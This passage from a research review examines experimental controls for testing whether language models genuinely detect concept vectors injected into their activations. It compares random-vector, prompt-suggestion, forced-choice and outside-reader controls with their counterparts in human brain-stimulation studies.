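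The depth of the injection matters too. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded only with injections in the first few layers and was close to guessing beyond about layer 10. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with injections two thirds of the way through, and Gemma3-27B with injections slightly past the middle. The forced-choice tests may therefore measure a different ability from the one that produces a spontaneous "yes, I detect an injected thought".

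Forced choice also doesn't show what the model notices. The model might pick the injected sentence because the injection makes it seem odd, as it might pick a sentence full of spelling mistakes. One check is to keep the injection and ask which sentence the model likes best. If it still picks the injected sentence, the injection is drawing the answer to that sentence regardless of the question.

Small models can learn the task by training on examples of their own injected sentences. Average accuracy with ten sentences rose from 9.6% to 60.6% for Llama 1B, from 14.4% to 34.7% for Llama 3B, and from 16.8% to 28.3% for Llama 8B. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* also reports that the skill carried over to comparing strengths, which the models had not practiced. Llama 1B's average on that task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but this is only about as accurate as guessing.

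### Forced choice in brain stimulation

Vision researchers have long used a version of this test called two-interval forced choice. *Electrical Microstimulation of Visual Cerebral Cortex Elevates Psychophysical Detection Thresholds* describes its use with four monkeys. Each trial had two quarter-second intervals, half a second apart, each with a tone. The stimulus appeared in one of them at random. The monkey then looked up to report the first interval or down to report the second, and earned juice for a correct answer. The monkeys first learned the task with a small white spot on a screen.

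An examiner could do the same with a patient by passing current in only one of two marked intervals and asking which one. A patient who expects to feel something may feel it in both intervals, but will then have to guess and will be right half the time. In a sham trial (vision researchers often call it a catch trial), the patient can avoid false positives by becoming more cautious, but in a two-interval test neither caution nor eagerness to report a sensation helps.

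This method is slow. A patient who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 trials right, so 20 trials per site is a reasonable minimum. If each of the two intervals in a trial lasts 15 seconds, to let after-effects fade, testing one site takes ten minutes. An examiner could test at most nine sites in a 90-minute session, so it makes sense to save the method for a few important reports.

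A general yes-bias is also less of a worry in patients. Lyu and colleagues classed 424 of their 660 stimulation sites as unresponsive, and patients must have mostly answered "no" there. If current made people say yes to anything, unresponsive sites would be rare. Stimulation could still cause a bias at only some sites, and an examiner could check for this by asking a plain factual question during a real pulse.

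Forced choice may also show that a subject can detect something they would not report unprompted. According to the review *Playing the electric light orchestra*, the sites where larger currents make patients see something are mostly around the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, and around an area that responds to faces. Monkeys can also detect current in other visual areas, but they seem to need extensive training first. As with Llama 1B, it is hard to know whether the training reveals an existing ability or creates a new one.

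### Looking for a "yes" direction inside the model

The controls so far compare answers or their probabilities, but researchers can also look for a bias toward "yes" inside the model. The simplest account is that one direction in the activations represents "yes", and the model reports an injection whenever a concept's vector points that way. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests this in Gemma3-27B in three ways.

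Macar and colleagues compared the concepts that the model detected fairly often with those that it usually missed. They subtracted the average vector of the missed concepts from that of the detected ones to get a direction that represents the difference between the two groups. They then split each concept's vector into a part along this direction and a remainder, replaced one of the two with the corresponding part from a random concept in the other group, and measured how often the model detected the resulting vector.

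| Vector | Detected concepts | Missed concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| With the part along the direction swapped | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| With the remainder swapped | 44.4% | 32.8% |

Swapping the part along this direction and swapping the remainder had effects of similar size. If the direction alone determined detection rates, the first swap would have exchanged the two original rates and the second would have changed nothing. The direction accounts for about 31% of the variation in detection rates between concepts, but much of the signal lies outside it.

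The second test used opposite vectors. For example, "justice" minus "bread" points exactly the opposite way from "bread" minus "justice". If the model detected injections only because they pushed it toward "yes", it should report at most one of the two, since the other would push it away from "yes". The model detected both opposites for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of well-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of usually missed concepts.

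Lindsey had seen something similar in Claude Opus 4.1, which detected reversed concept vectors about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4. The words it named, such as "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern, so it was probably making them up even if it had detected an injection.

The third test concerns the components that make Gemma3-27B answer "No" by default unless an injection suppresses them. The strongest is most active without an injection and becomes less active as injection strength increases in either direction, so opposite vectors can have the same effect. A very large number of earlier components carry the signal to it. Each responds to injections in its own preferred direction and slightly suppresses the default "No".

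Macar and colleagues also examined the 200 components that push hardest toward "Yes". Resetting these components to their no-injection values made no meaningful difference to detection, which should have disappeared if injections worked by switching on a "yes" signal. Copying the components' values from injection trials into trials without an injected vector produced almost no reports.

These results are strong evidence against a single "yes" direction, but they do not rule out a general bias. Many of the components behind the default "No" also respond to negative answers in ordinary text. If an injection suppresses them regardless of the question, the model will also become more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. Researchers could test this directly by recording the same components while asking unrelated questions under the same injections. If the mechanism is specific to injected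 thoughts, the components should stay active.

### Is the model only less certain?

*Introspection or entropy?*, a post on an online forum, proposes instead that injections make the model less sure of any answer. This would move a model toward "yes" if it strongly favors "no", and toward "no" if it strongly favors "yes". On this account, a model reports injected thoughts only because it usually answers "no" when asked about them.

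The author tested 14 open models with 50 concepts, comparing the change in logits on the injected-thought question with the change on questions like "Is the Earth flat?" Averaged over all models, the injected-thought question moved only 0.013 logits more, because large differences in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The gap was +4.14 in one small Qwen model and +3.27 in Llama 3B, but −2.79 in OLMo 7B and −2.83 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

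The model's answer without an injection best predicted the size of the change. The more strongly the model favored "no", the more an injection moved it toward "yes". To check this, the author reversed the question to ask "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" and also used factual questions with obvious yes answers, such as "Is the Earth round?" The factual answers should move toward "no" if injections reduce certainty, but further toward "yes" if injections simply favor "yes".

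The factual answers moved toward "no" in several models, including Gemma 27B and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen, and toward "yes" in Gemma 1B and Mistral 123B. After an injection, Qwen 14B became more likely to say that the trial was a control. The author is unsure why, but found the pattern clearer after plotting each question by its starting point instead of averaging by model.

In another test, the author asked about one concept, such as "oceans", while injecting a very different one, such as "masquerades". None of the models was significantly more likely to say yes when the injected concept matched the one in the question. The author takes this as evidence against introspection, but we would also expect it from a model that notices a disturbance without knowing its content, which is how Lederman and Mahowald interpret their own results. The test therefore can't distinguish noticing a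 disturbance from a bias toward saying yes.

The uncertainty explanation fits several of the findings above well. Opposite vectors could both make a model less certain, so uncertainty can account for detections that a "yes" direction cannot. It also fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that Qwen3-235B, without an injection, wrongly said that it could remember previous conversations and that a household fire could destroy a diamond, but with injections said yes on only 54.0% and 51.5% of trials, respectively. However, Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without an injection, and some of the answers that weren't yes may have been incoherent text.

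Other findings are hard to explain by uncertainty. Complete uncertainty would make "yes" and "no" equally likely, so it should not push the detection rate much above 50%, but Gemma3-27B detected the vector for "trees" 97% of the time and the vector for "monuments" never. The direction that separates detected from missed concepts also seems to contradict this explanation, because its detected end is associated with words like "facts" and "knowledge" and its missed end with "confused" and "ambiguous".

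The control questions in *Latent Introspection* are evidence against the idea that an injection weakens the model's preference for "no" on every question. On the injected-thought question, the yes-minus-no logit difference went from about −4.8 to −0.4, so the preference for "no" shrank by more than 90%. If the difference on a question about penguins started at −10 and shrank by 90%, the chance of "yes" would rise to about 27%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found changes of less than 0.2 points on questions like that.

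A difference between the two experiments may account for this. In a reply to the post, a member of the *Latent Introspection* team pointed out that the author had left the vector on while the model answered. The team removes it before asking the question, which should reduce any direct disturbance of the answer. The uncertainty explanation may therefore apply to many small models under continuous injection but not to models that have to rely on traces of an earlier injection. The post's author also says that the results need repeating in larger models, including the Claude models that Lindsey tested, and don't show that open models cannot introspect at all.

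## Comparing the injection with other disturbances and with suggestion

A model that reports injected thoughts but doesn't answer yes to absurd questions under the same injection may still not be detecting the concept. It could be reacting to any disturbance of its activations, to a concept that a vector or the prompt has made unusually prominent, or to something odd it reads in its own answer. To test these explanations, researchers need comparison trials that reproduce the suspected cause without injecting the concept.

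### Random vectors of the same length

The simplest comparison is with a vector that represents no concept. The researcher generates a random vector, scales it to the same length as the concept's vector, and adds it at the same layer and tokens. (A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (2, 0, −2) has a length of about 2.8.) If the model reports an injection as often with random vectors as with concept vectors, its "yes" answers don't depend on the concept.

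Lindsey got 9 reports of an injected thought in 100 trials with random vectors, and only at high strength. He got none without a vector, so a meaningless disturbance seems enough to produce an occasional "yes". Concept vectors worked more often and at lower strengths, which suggests that Claude was not just reacting to the size of the vector.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran the same comparison on their six models that accept images. They set the length of each vector as a fraction of the length of the activations it was added to, so that concept and random vectors were equally large relative to those activations. Gemma-3-27B reported 44.7% of the concepts and none of 150 random vectors. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61.3% of the concepts and 9.3% of the random vectors. LLaVA-1.5-7B hardly distinguished the two, reporting 30.0% of the concepts and 21.3% of the random vectors.

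If we count reports on random-vector trials as false positives, d′ is about 1.6 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.27 for LLaVA. Most of LLaVA's reports could therefore be reactions to disturbance in general. The result for Qwen3-VL-8B is more puzzling because the model responded differently to concept vectors and random vectors but almost never named the right concept. One possible reason is that a concept vector disrupts the model more than a random vector of the same length.

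### Why equal length is not equal disturbance

A random vector can be as long as a concept vector and still change the output much less, because the later layers of a model respond strongly to some directions in the activations and weakly to others. A concept vector comes from activations that occur when the model processes real text, so it is likely to point in a direction that later layers use, while a random vector probably does not. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations are lists of 3,584 numbers, a random vector typically has only about 1.7% of its length along any particular direction (1 divided by the square root of 3,584).

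A researcher can instead match the vectors by their effect. In his August 2026 study of eight open models, Ferrara compared the probabilities a model gave to every possible next token before and after an intervention, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

Here p is a token's probability without the intervention, q is its probability with it, m is the average of the two, and Σ is the sum over all tokens. D is zero if the probabilities don't change. If the intervention moves a model from an even split between two words to 90% and 10%, D is about 0.10 (with natural logarithms). The researcher lengthens or shortens the random vector until its average D equals that of the intervention under test.

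The conclusion can depend on how the random control vectors are matched to the concept vectors. Suppose a model reports an injection in 40% of trials with concept vectors, 2% of trials with random vectors of equal length, and 35% of trials with random vectors that disturb the output equally. If the equal-length vectors are the control, d′ is 1.8 and the model seems to recognize concepts. But d′ is only 0.13 when the disturbance-matched vectors are the control, and nearly everything the model detected was disruption.

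Matching for disturbance also has weaknesses. The random vector usually has to be longer than the concept vector to have the same effect on the output, so a model that reacts to unusually large activations could report the random one more often. Two vectors with the same D can also affect the output differently. For example, one might make the model talk about bread while the other makes it slightly incoherent. The strongest result would be for a model to report concept vectors more often than both kinds of random vector.

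The matching can also fail in practice. Ferrara matched the disturbances closely in Qwen2.5-7B, where the average D was 0.231 for the random vector and 0.234 for the intervention. In Mistral-7B, the random vector disturbed the output about 40% more than the intervention did (0.080 against 0.057). For the other six models, he fixed only the length of the random vector. Only one of the eight models therefore had a properly matched control.

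### Stimulating a silent site

Stimulating a silent site with the same current is the nearest surgical equivalent of injecting a random vector of equal length. Lyu and colleagues found silent sites within 5 millimeters of responsive ones. At both sites the patient hears the same equipment, waits the same time and receives the same current, so none of these can explain a report that occurs only at the responsive site.

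If the team calls a site silent because the patient reported nothing there, a low rate of reports from those same trials proves nothing. The examiner needs to run new trials at that site, mixed with trials at the responsive site, and ask about both in the same way.

Equal current has the same limitation as equal length. The same current may affect one patch of tissue much more than another, so a patient might feel nothing at the silent site because the current did little there. An examiner could record how much each pulse changes activity at nearby electrodes and adjust the current to try to match the disturbance. Safety limits give the examiner less room to adjust the current than a researcher has with a model. Even then, a similar change in the recordings would not guarantee a similar change in the brain.

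### A concept that comes from the prompt

Injecting a random vector can't test whether a model would also report a concept introduced through ordinary text, because a random vector has no meaning. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested this with an extreme form of suggestion. In addition to injection trials and trials with no intervention, they ran trials without injection in which the prompt began with 20 sentences about a concept. These included "You are obsessed with" the concept and claims that it is life and the answer to everything. The concepts included apples, sushi, justice and Zurich.

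The prompt then gave the usual explanation of injected thoughts and ended with "Trial 1: What do you detect?" On real injection trials, the researchers added the vector while the model processed that last line. The model had to start its answer with a number for its verdict, so it couldn't write about the concept first and then infer an injection from its own words. The researchers also removed the vector before the answer began, except with Gemma-3-27B, where injecting only into the prompt had no effect on what the model wrote.

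In one version of the test, the model could say only whether or not there was an injected thought. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B did well by the usual standard, giving very few false positives on trials with no intervention and reporting a good share of the injections. Llama reported a larger share than Claude Opus 4.1 had in Lindsey's experiment. But both models also often reported an injected thought when the concept came only from the prompt.

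In the other version, the model could also answer that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B performed close to chance and chose "injection" too often. Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had been done. When the researchers presented the instructions as a conversation, Llama labeled real injections as "injection" and "prompt manipulation" about equally often. Gemma-3-27B also passed the test with two possible answers and failed the one with three.

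These results show that the usual false positive rate, which comes from no-injection trials with a neutral prompt, is incomplete. Those trials measure how often a model reports a thought when no concept stands out, but not how often it would when one stands out for an ordinary reason. If a model reports a thought on 60% of injection trials, none of 100 neutral trials and 50% of trials with an obsessive prompt, its d′ is about 2.8 against the neutral trials and 0.25 against the obsessive ones. The smaller figure is more relevant to any experiment where the concept might also appear in the conversation.

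Suggestion cannot explain the detections on Lindsey's injection trials in this way, because his prompt named no concept. The obsessive prompts instead cast doubt on the model's explanation that someone had injected a thought.

### Weaknesses of the prompt test

In the obsessive prompt, someone tells the model 20 times to think about sushi and then says that he can put thoughts into its mind. If the model has only two answers to choose from, "injected thought" is a reasonable description of this, because the other answer is no better. A patient who could answer only "the current was on" or "nothing happened" would have the same difficulty if the examiner had just touched their hand.

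The test with three answers solves this problem but creates another. The manipulation appears at the start of the prompt, so a model could recognize it by reading, without any access to its own state. A model that fails to recognize it probably misunderstands the labels or favors one of them. Qwen-3-32B's preference for "nothing" would hide any ability to tell the two interventions apart.

The choice of layer also makes the task harder. Singh and colleagues used the layer and strength at which each model detected injections best, and for Llama-3.1-70B that was layer 2 of 80. Adding a concept's vector that early in the network may be much like changing the words of the prompt. Lindsey's best results came from injections about two thirds of the way through, where the concept appears without the earlier processing that would normally produce it. Telling an injection from a prompt might be easier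 there, although the Llama search included several later layers and none gave better detection.

A subtler prompt would be a fairer comparison. A researcher could have the model read a page about bread, without telling it to be obsessed with bread, and then ask the question. Comparing its answers with those it gives after reading a page on another topic, and with those it gives when a "bread" vector is injected, would show whether ordinary exposure to a topic is enough to produce a report.

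### Noticing a change and knowing where it came from

Someone defending the detection results can reply that noticing a change and knowing its source are different abilities. Fox and Parvizi's patients who reported lingering smells on sham trials may have smelled what they reported and been wrong only about its timing. Similarly, a model might detect that "bread" is unusually active without being able to tell whether a vector or a paragraph caused it.

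Singh and colleagues accept the distinction. They write that a system could monitor the content of its own states without knowing where that content came from, and could also get the source right without monitoring anything. For example, a simple rule of answering "altered" whenever the activations are unusually large would detect many injections. Some prompts also probably put a model into almost the same internal state as an injection does, in which case even perfect self-monitoring could not distinguish the two. They conclude that the usual test cannot establish self-monitoring, but this does not show that models lack it.

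Reality monitoring is psychologists' term for the ability to separate what we perceive from what we imagine. The experiments by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues test this ability directly, because each model had to say both what it saw in a picture and what had been injected. The standard prompt included a sentence saying that an injected thought is separate from the image. With a plain gray image, removing that sentence lowered Gemma-3-27B's rate of correctly naming the concept as a thought from 34.7% to 10.0%, and raised the share of trials on which it claimed to see the concept from 23% to 65%. The injected vector was the same, so the wording changed only whether the model attributed the concept to a thought or to the image.

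The researchers then injected vectors into the part of the prompt that holds the image. When they injected vectors made from pictures of an object at one layer, Gemma said it saw the object on almost half of trials and reported an injection on at most 2%. With random vectors in the same place, it never said it saw the object, but at high strength it reported an injection on up to 46% of trials.

An unrelated object in the picture also lowered Gemma's detection rate at its best layer from 44.7% to 15.3%, and its rate of correctly naming the concept as a thought from 34.7% to 2.7%. If the model had direct knowledge of where each concept came from, a picture of a laptop should not make it so much worse at reporting an injected airplane concept.

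Gemma's correct answers depended on the question, however, and not only on the vector making the concept's name more likely. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used the same injection but asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning thoughts or injections. Gemma gave the exact concept on 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when it was asked about an injected thought. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B showed the reverse pattern, naming the concept on 10.7% of trials when asked for the first word and 6.0% when asked about a thought. Ordinary steering could explain all of its correct answers.

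### Eight open models that could not tell

Ferrara combined several of these comparisons in one experiment and found no effect for them to explain. He tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters on questions from standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills. On some runs, he changed the model's activations while it processed a question, then asked the model whether anything in its computation had changed. He paired each of these runs with a sham run that used the same question but left the activations alone, so an unusual question could not favor one condition.

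In the largest set of trials, the models' reports were at chance (AUROC 0.5007). The two models in that set reached chance in opposite ways. In a smaller set, Qwen2.5-7B never reported a change, while Mistral-7B reported one on 94.9% of intervention trials and 89.5% of shams. Most of the other models gave more varied answers, but none of them reliably distinguished interventions from shams.

Random vectors sometimes produced more reports than the intervention under test. Phi-4 reported a change on 58% of trials with a random vector and 29.5% with the intervention, and GLM-4-9B did so on 38% and 6.7%, respectively. Without the random vectors, a researcher might have concluded from the intervention trials that the models recognized a particular change. But these two models are among the six without disturbance matching, so the random vectors may have disrupted them more than the intervention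 did.

Ferrara also checked that there was something to detect. He trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B at the layer he had changed, and they correctly classified 46 and 36 of 48 new examples, respectively. Probes at later layers give stronger evidence, because a probe at the changed layer directly reads the numbers he altered. The later probes made no errors, including close to the point where the model starts to write, so the information reached the end of the network even though it did not appear in the answer.

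He trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report changes, and it scored perfectly on the one kind of change he used for both training and testing, in which random directions replaced the activations of the first three tokens. That score does not show that every intervention in the study was equally easy to notice.

### Why others found detection

The most obvious difference from the positive results is the type of intervention. Ferrara set activations to zero, rescaled them, added noise or replaced them, whereas Lindsey added a vector for a named concept. A model with a "bread" vector has a concept it could report, but a model that has lost part of its activations may only process the question a little worse, and nothing in its training would have taught it to describe that.

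The layer and strength may also have been wrong for detection. Most of the trials changed layer 16, which is two thirds of the way through the shallowest model but a third of the way through the deepest. In Gemma-3-27B, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found a correct identification rate of 0% a third of the way through the model and 38% about three fifths of the way through. A researcher who tried only one setting could easily miss the ability. However, Ferrara tested three of his models at six depths, and with changes to other components, and still found nothing.

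Model size probably matters too, since Claude Opus 4.1 and the open models with the clearest detection are larger than any of these eight. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B, one of the eight, showed some sign of detecting injected concepts in the two-answer test by Singh and colleagues.

Finally, the instructions differed. Ferrara told each model to act as a careful introspection assistant and to answer only in a fixed format, which can reduce detection, as it did in Gemma3-27B. His result is good evidence that these models do not report general changes to their activations when asked in this way, but much weaker evidence about whether a larger model can report an injected concept.

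### Readers who see only the text

A researcher can check whether a model has only inferred the intervention from its own words by showing the text to a reader who has no access to the model's activations. If the reader guesses the intervention as well as the model does, inference from the text is enough to explain the model's report.

In the study of eight models, the reader was a second copy of the same model, without any intervention. This was a weak control for the main comparison because the question came before the model had written anything, so the copy saw only the original task and had no altered answer to learn from. This weakness did not affect the conclusion, since the models had no success that needed explaining.

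Ferrara made much better use of readers in his November 2026 study of injected pain, sadness and fear. He compared four ways of judging the result.

| Who judges | Vector during the judgment | Text being judged |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Present in the earlier text, and in some trials throughout | Its own altered answer |
| The model, from text only | None | Its own altered answer |
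| The model, about someone else | Present throughout | A neutral passage |
| An outside reader | None | The altered answer, presented as someone else's |

He also included ordinary shams and random vectors matched for disturbance to within about 3%. The text-only judgment shows how much the model can work out from its own words. The neutral passage controls for the possibility that a vector for sadness may make everything seem sad. If the model finds sadness in a description of a kitchen table, we learn little from its report of sadness in itself.

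The models almost never reported an injected emotion that they could not have inferred from the text. The comparison of self-reports with text-only reports in the smaller models covered 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and strength, with 120 tasks in each. In 106 combinations, the model never named the emotion with the vector present on a task where it had failed to name it from the text alone. This happened on one task in each of the other two combinations.

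When the vector stayed on during the question at the highest strength, Llama-3.1-8B reported pain in itself on 37.8% of trials and in 38.3% of the neutral passages, so the vector was affecting its judgments of whatever it was asked about. Fear was a partial exception, since Qwen2.5-7B reported it in itself on 37.2% of trials and in the neutral passage on only 7.5%. A few other combinations of model and emotion showed smaller differences in the same direction.

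Outside readers often did better than the models. At the highest strength, the readers recognized pain in 15% to 79% of the altered answers, depending on the model. The text contained clues that the models rarely used when asked about their own state. A text-only report from the same model can therefore underestimate how much the text reveals, so a researcher who finds a positive result should also test it against an outside reader.

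This study also helps narrow down the reasons for the earlier negative result. Its vectors stood for emotions with familiar names, one of its prompts followed the style of Lindsey's, and its largest model had 32 billion parameters. The models still reported almost nothing, so neither the unusual interventions nor the wording can fully explain why the eight failed. However, these comparisons used only one layer in each model, and another layer might have worked.

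### Which control answers which question

No single control accounts for every possible cause of a "yes" answer. The table lists the main controls, each with its closest equivalent for a patient. Some of these equivalents are proposals, not established practice.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Counterpart in brain stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-injection trial | Reports that occur without any vector | Effects of the vector other than detection, such as yes-bias | Sham trial |
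| Unrelated question under the same injection | A push toward "yes" on every question | A bias that appears only when the model is unsure, or only for strange claims | A plain factual question during a real pulse |
| Choosing where the injection was | Any general readiness to say yes | Whether the model notices more than that one place seems odd | Choosing which of two intervals had the current |
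| Random vector of equal length | A reaction to any vector of that size | The random vector may disturb the model less | The same current at a silent site nearby |
| Random vector matched for disturbance | A reaction to disrupted output in general | Differences that the measure of disturbance misses | Current at another site, adjusted until recordings show a similar change |
| Concept suggested by the prompt | The idea that only an injection produces such a report, if the model also reports suggested concepts | Whether the model notices the concept but mistakes its source | Sham trial after the examiner suggests a particular sensation |
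| Asking for any word under the same injection | Naming the concept only because the vector makes the word likely | Whether the model knows that the concept was injected | Asking for the first word that comes to mind during a pulse |
| Text-only report by the same model | Inference from its own altered words | Clues in the text that the model fails to use | Patient watches a recording of their own behavior and guesses whether the current was on |
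| Outside reader | Inference from clues that anyone could see | Clues that a better reader would find | Another person makes the same guess from the recording |
| Judging someone else's text under the same injection | A vector that colors every judgment | Effects specific to questions about oneself that do not involve detection | Patient judges the mood of a stranger's face during a pulse |
| Trained detector or probe | A negative result caused by a missing signal (probe) or by faulty scoring (detector) | Whether an untrained model can use the signal | Recordings that show a change in brain activity when the patient reports nothing |
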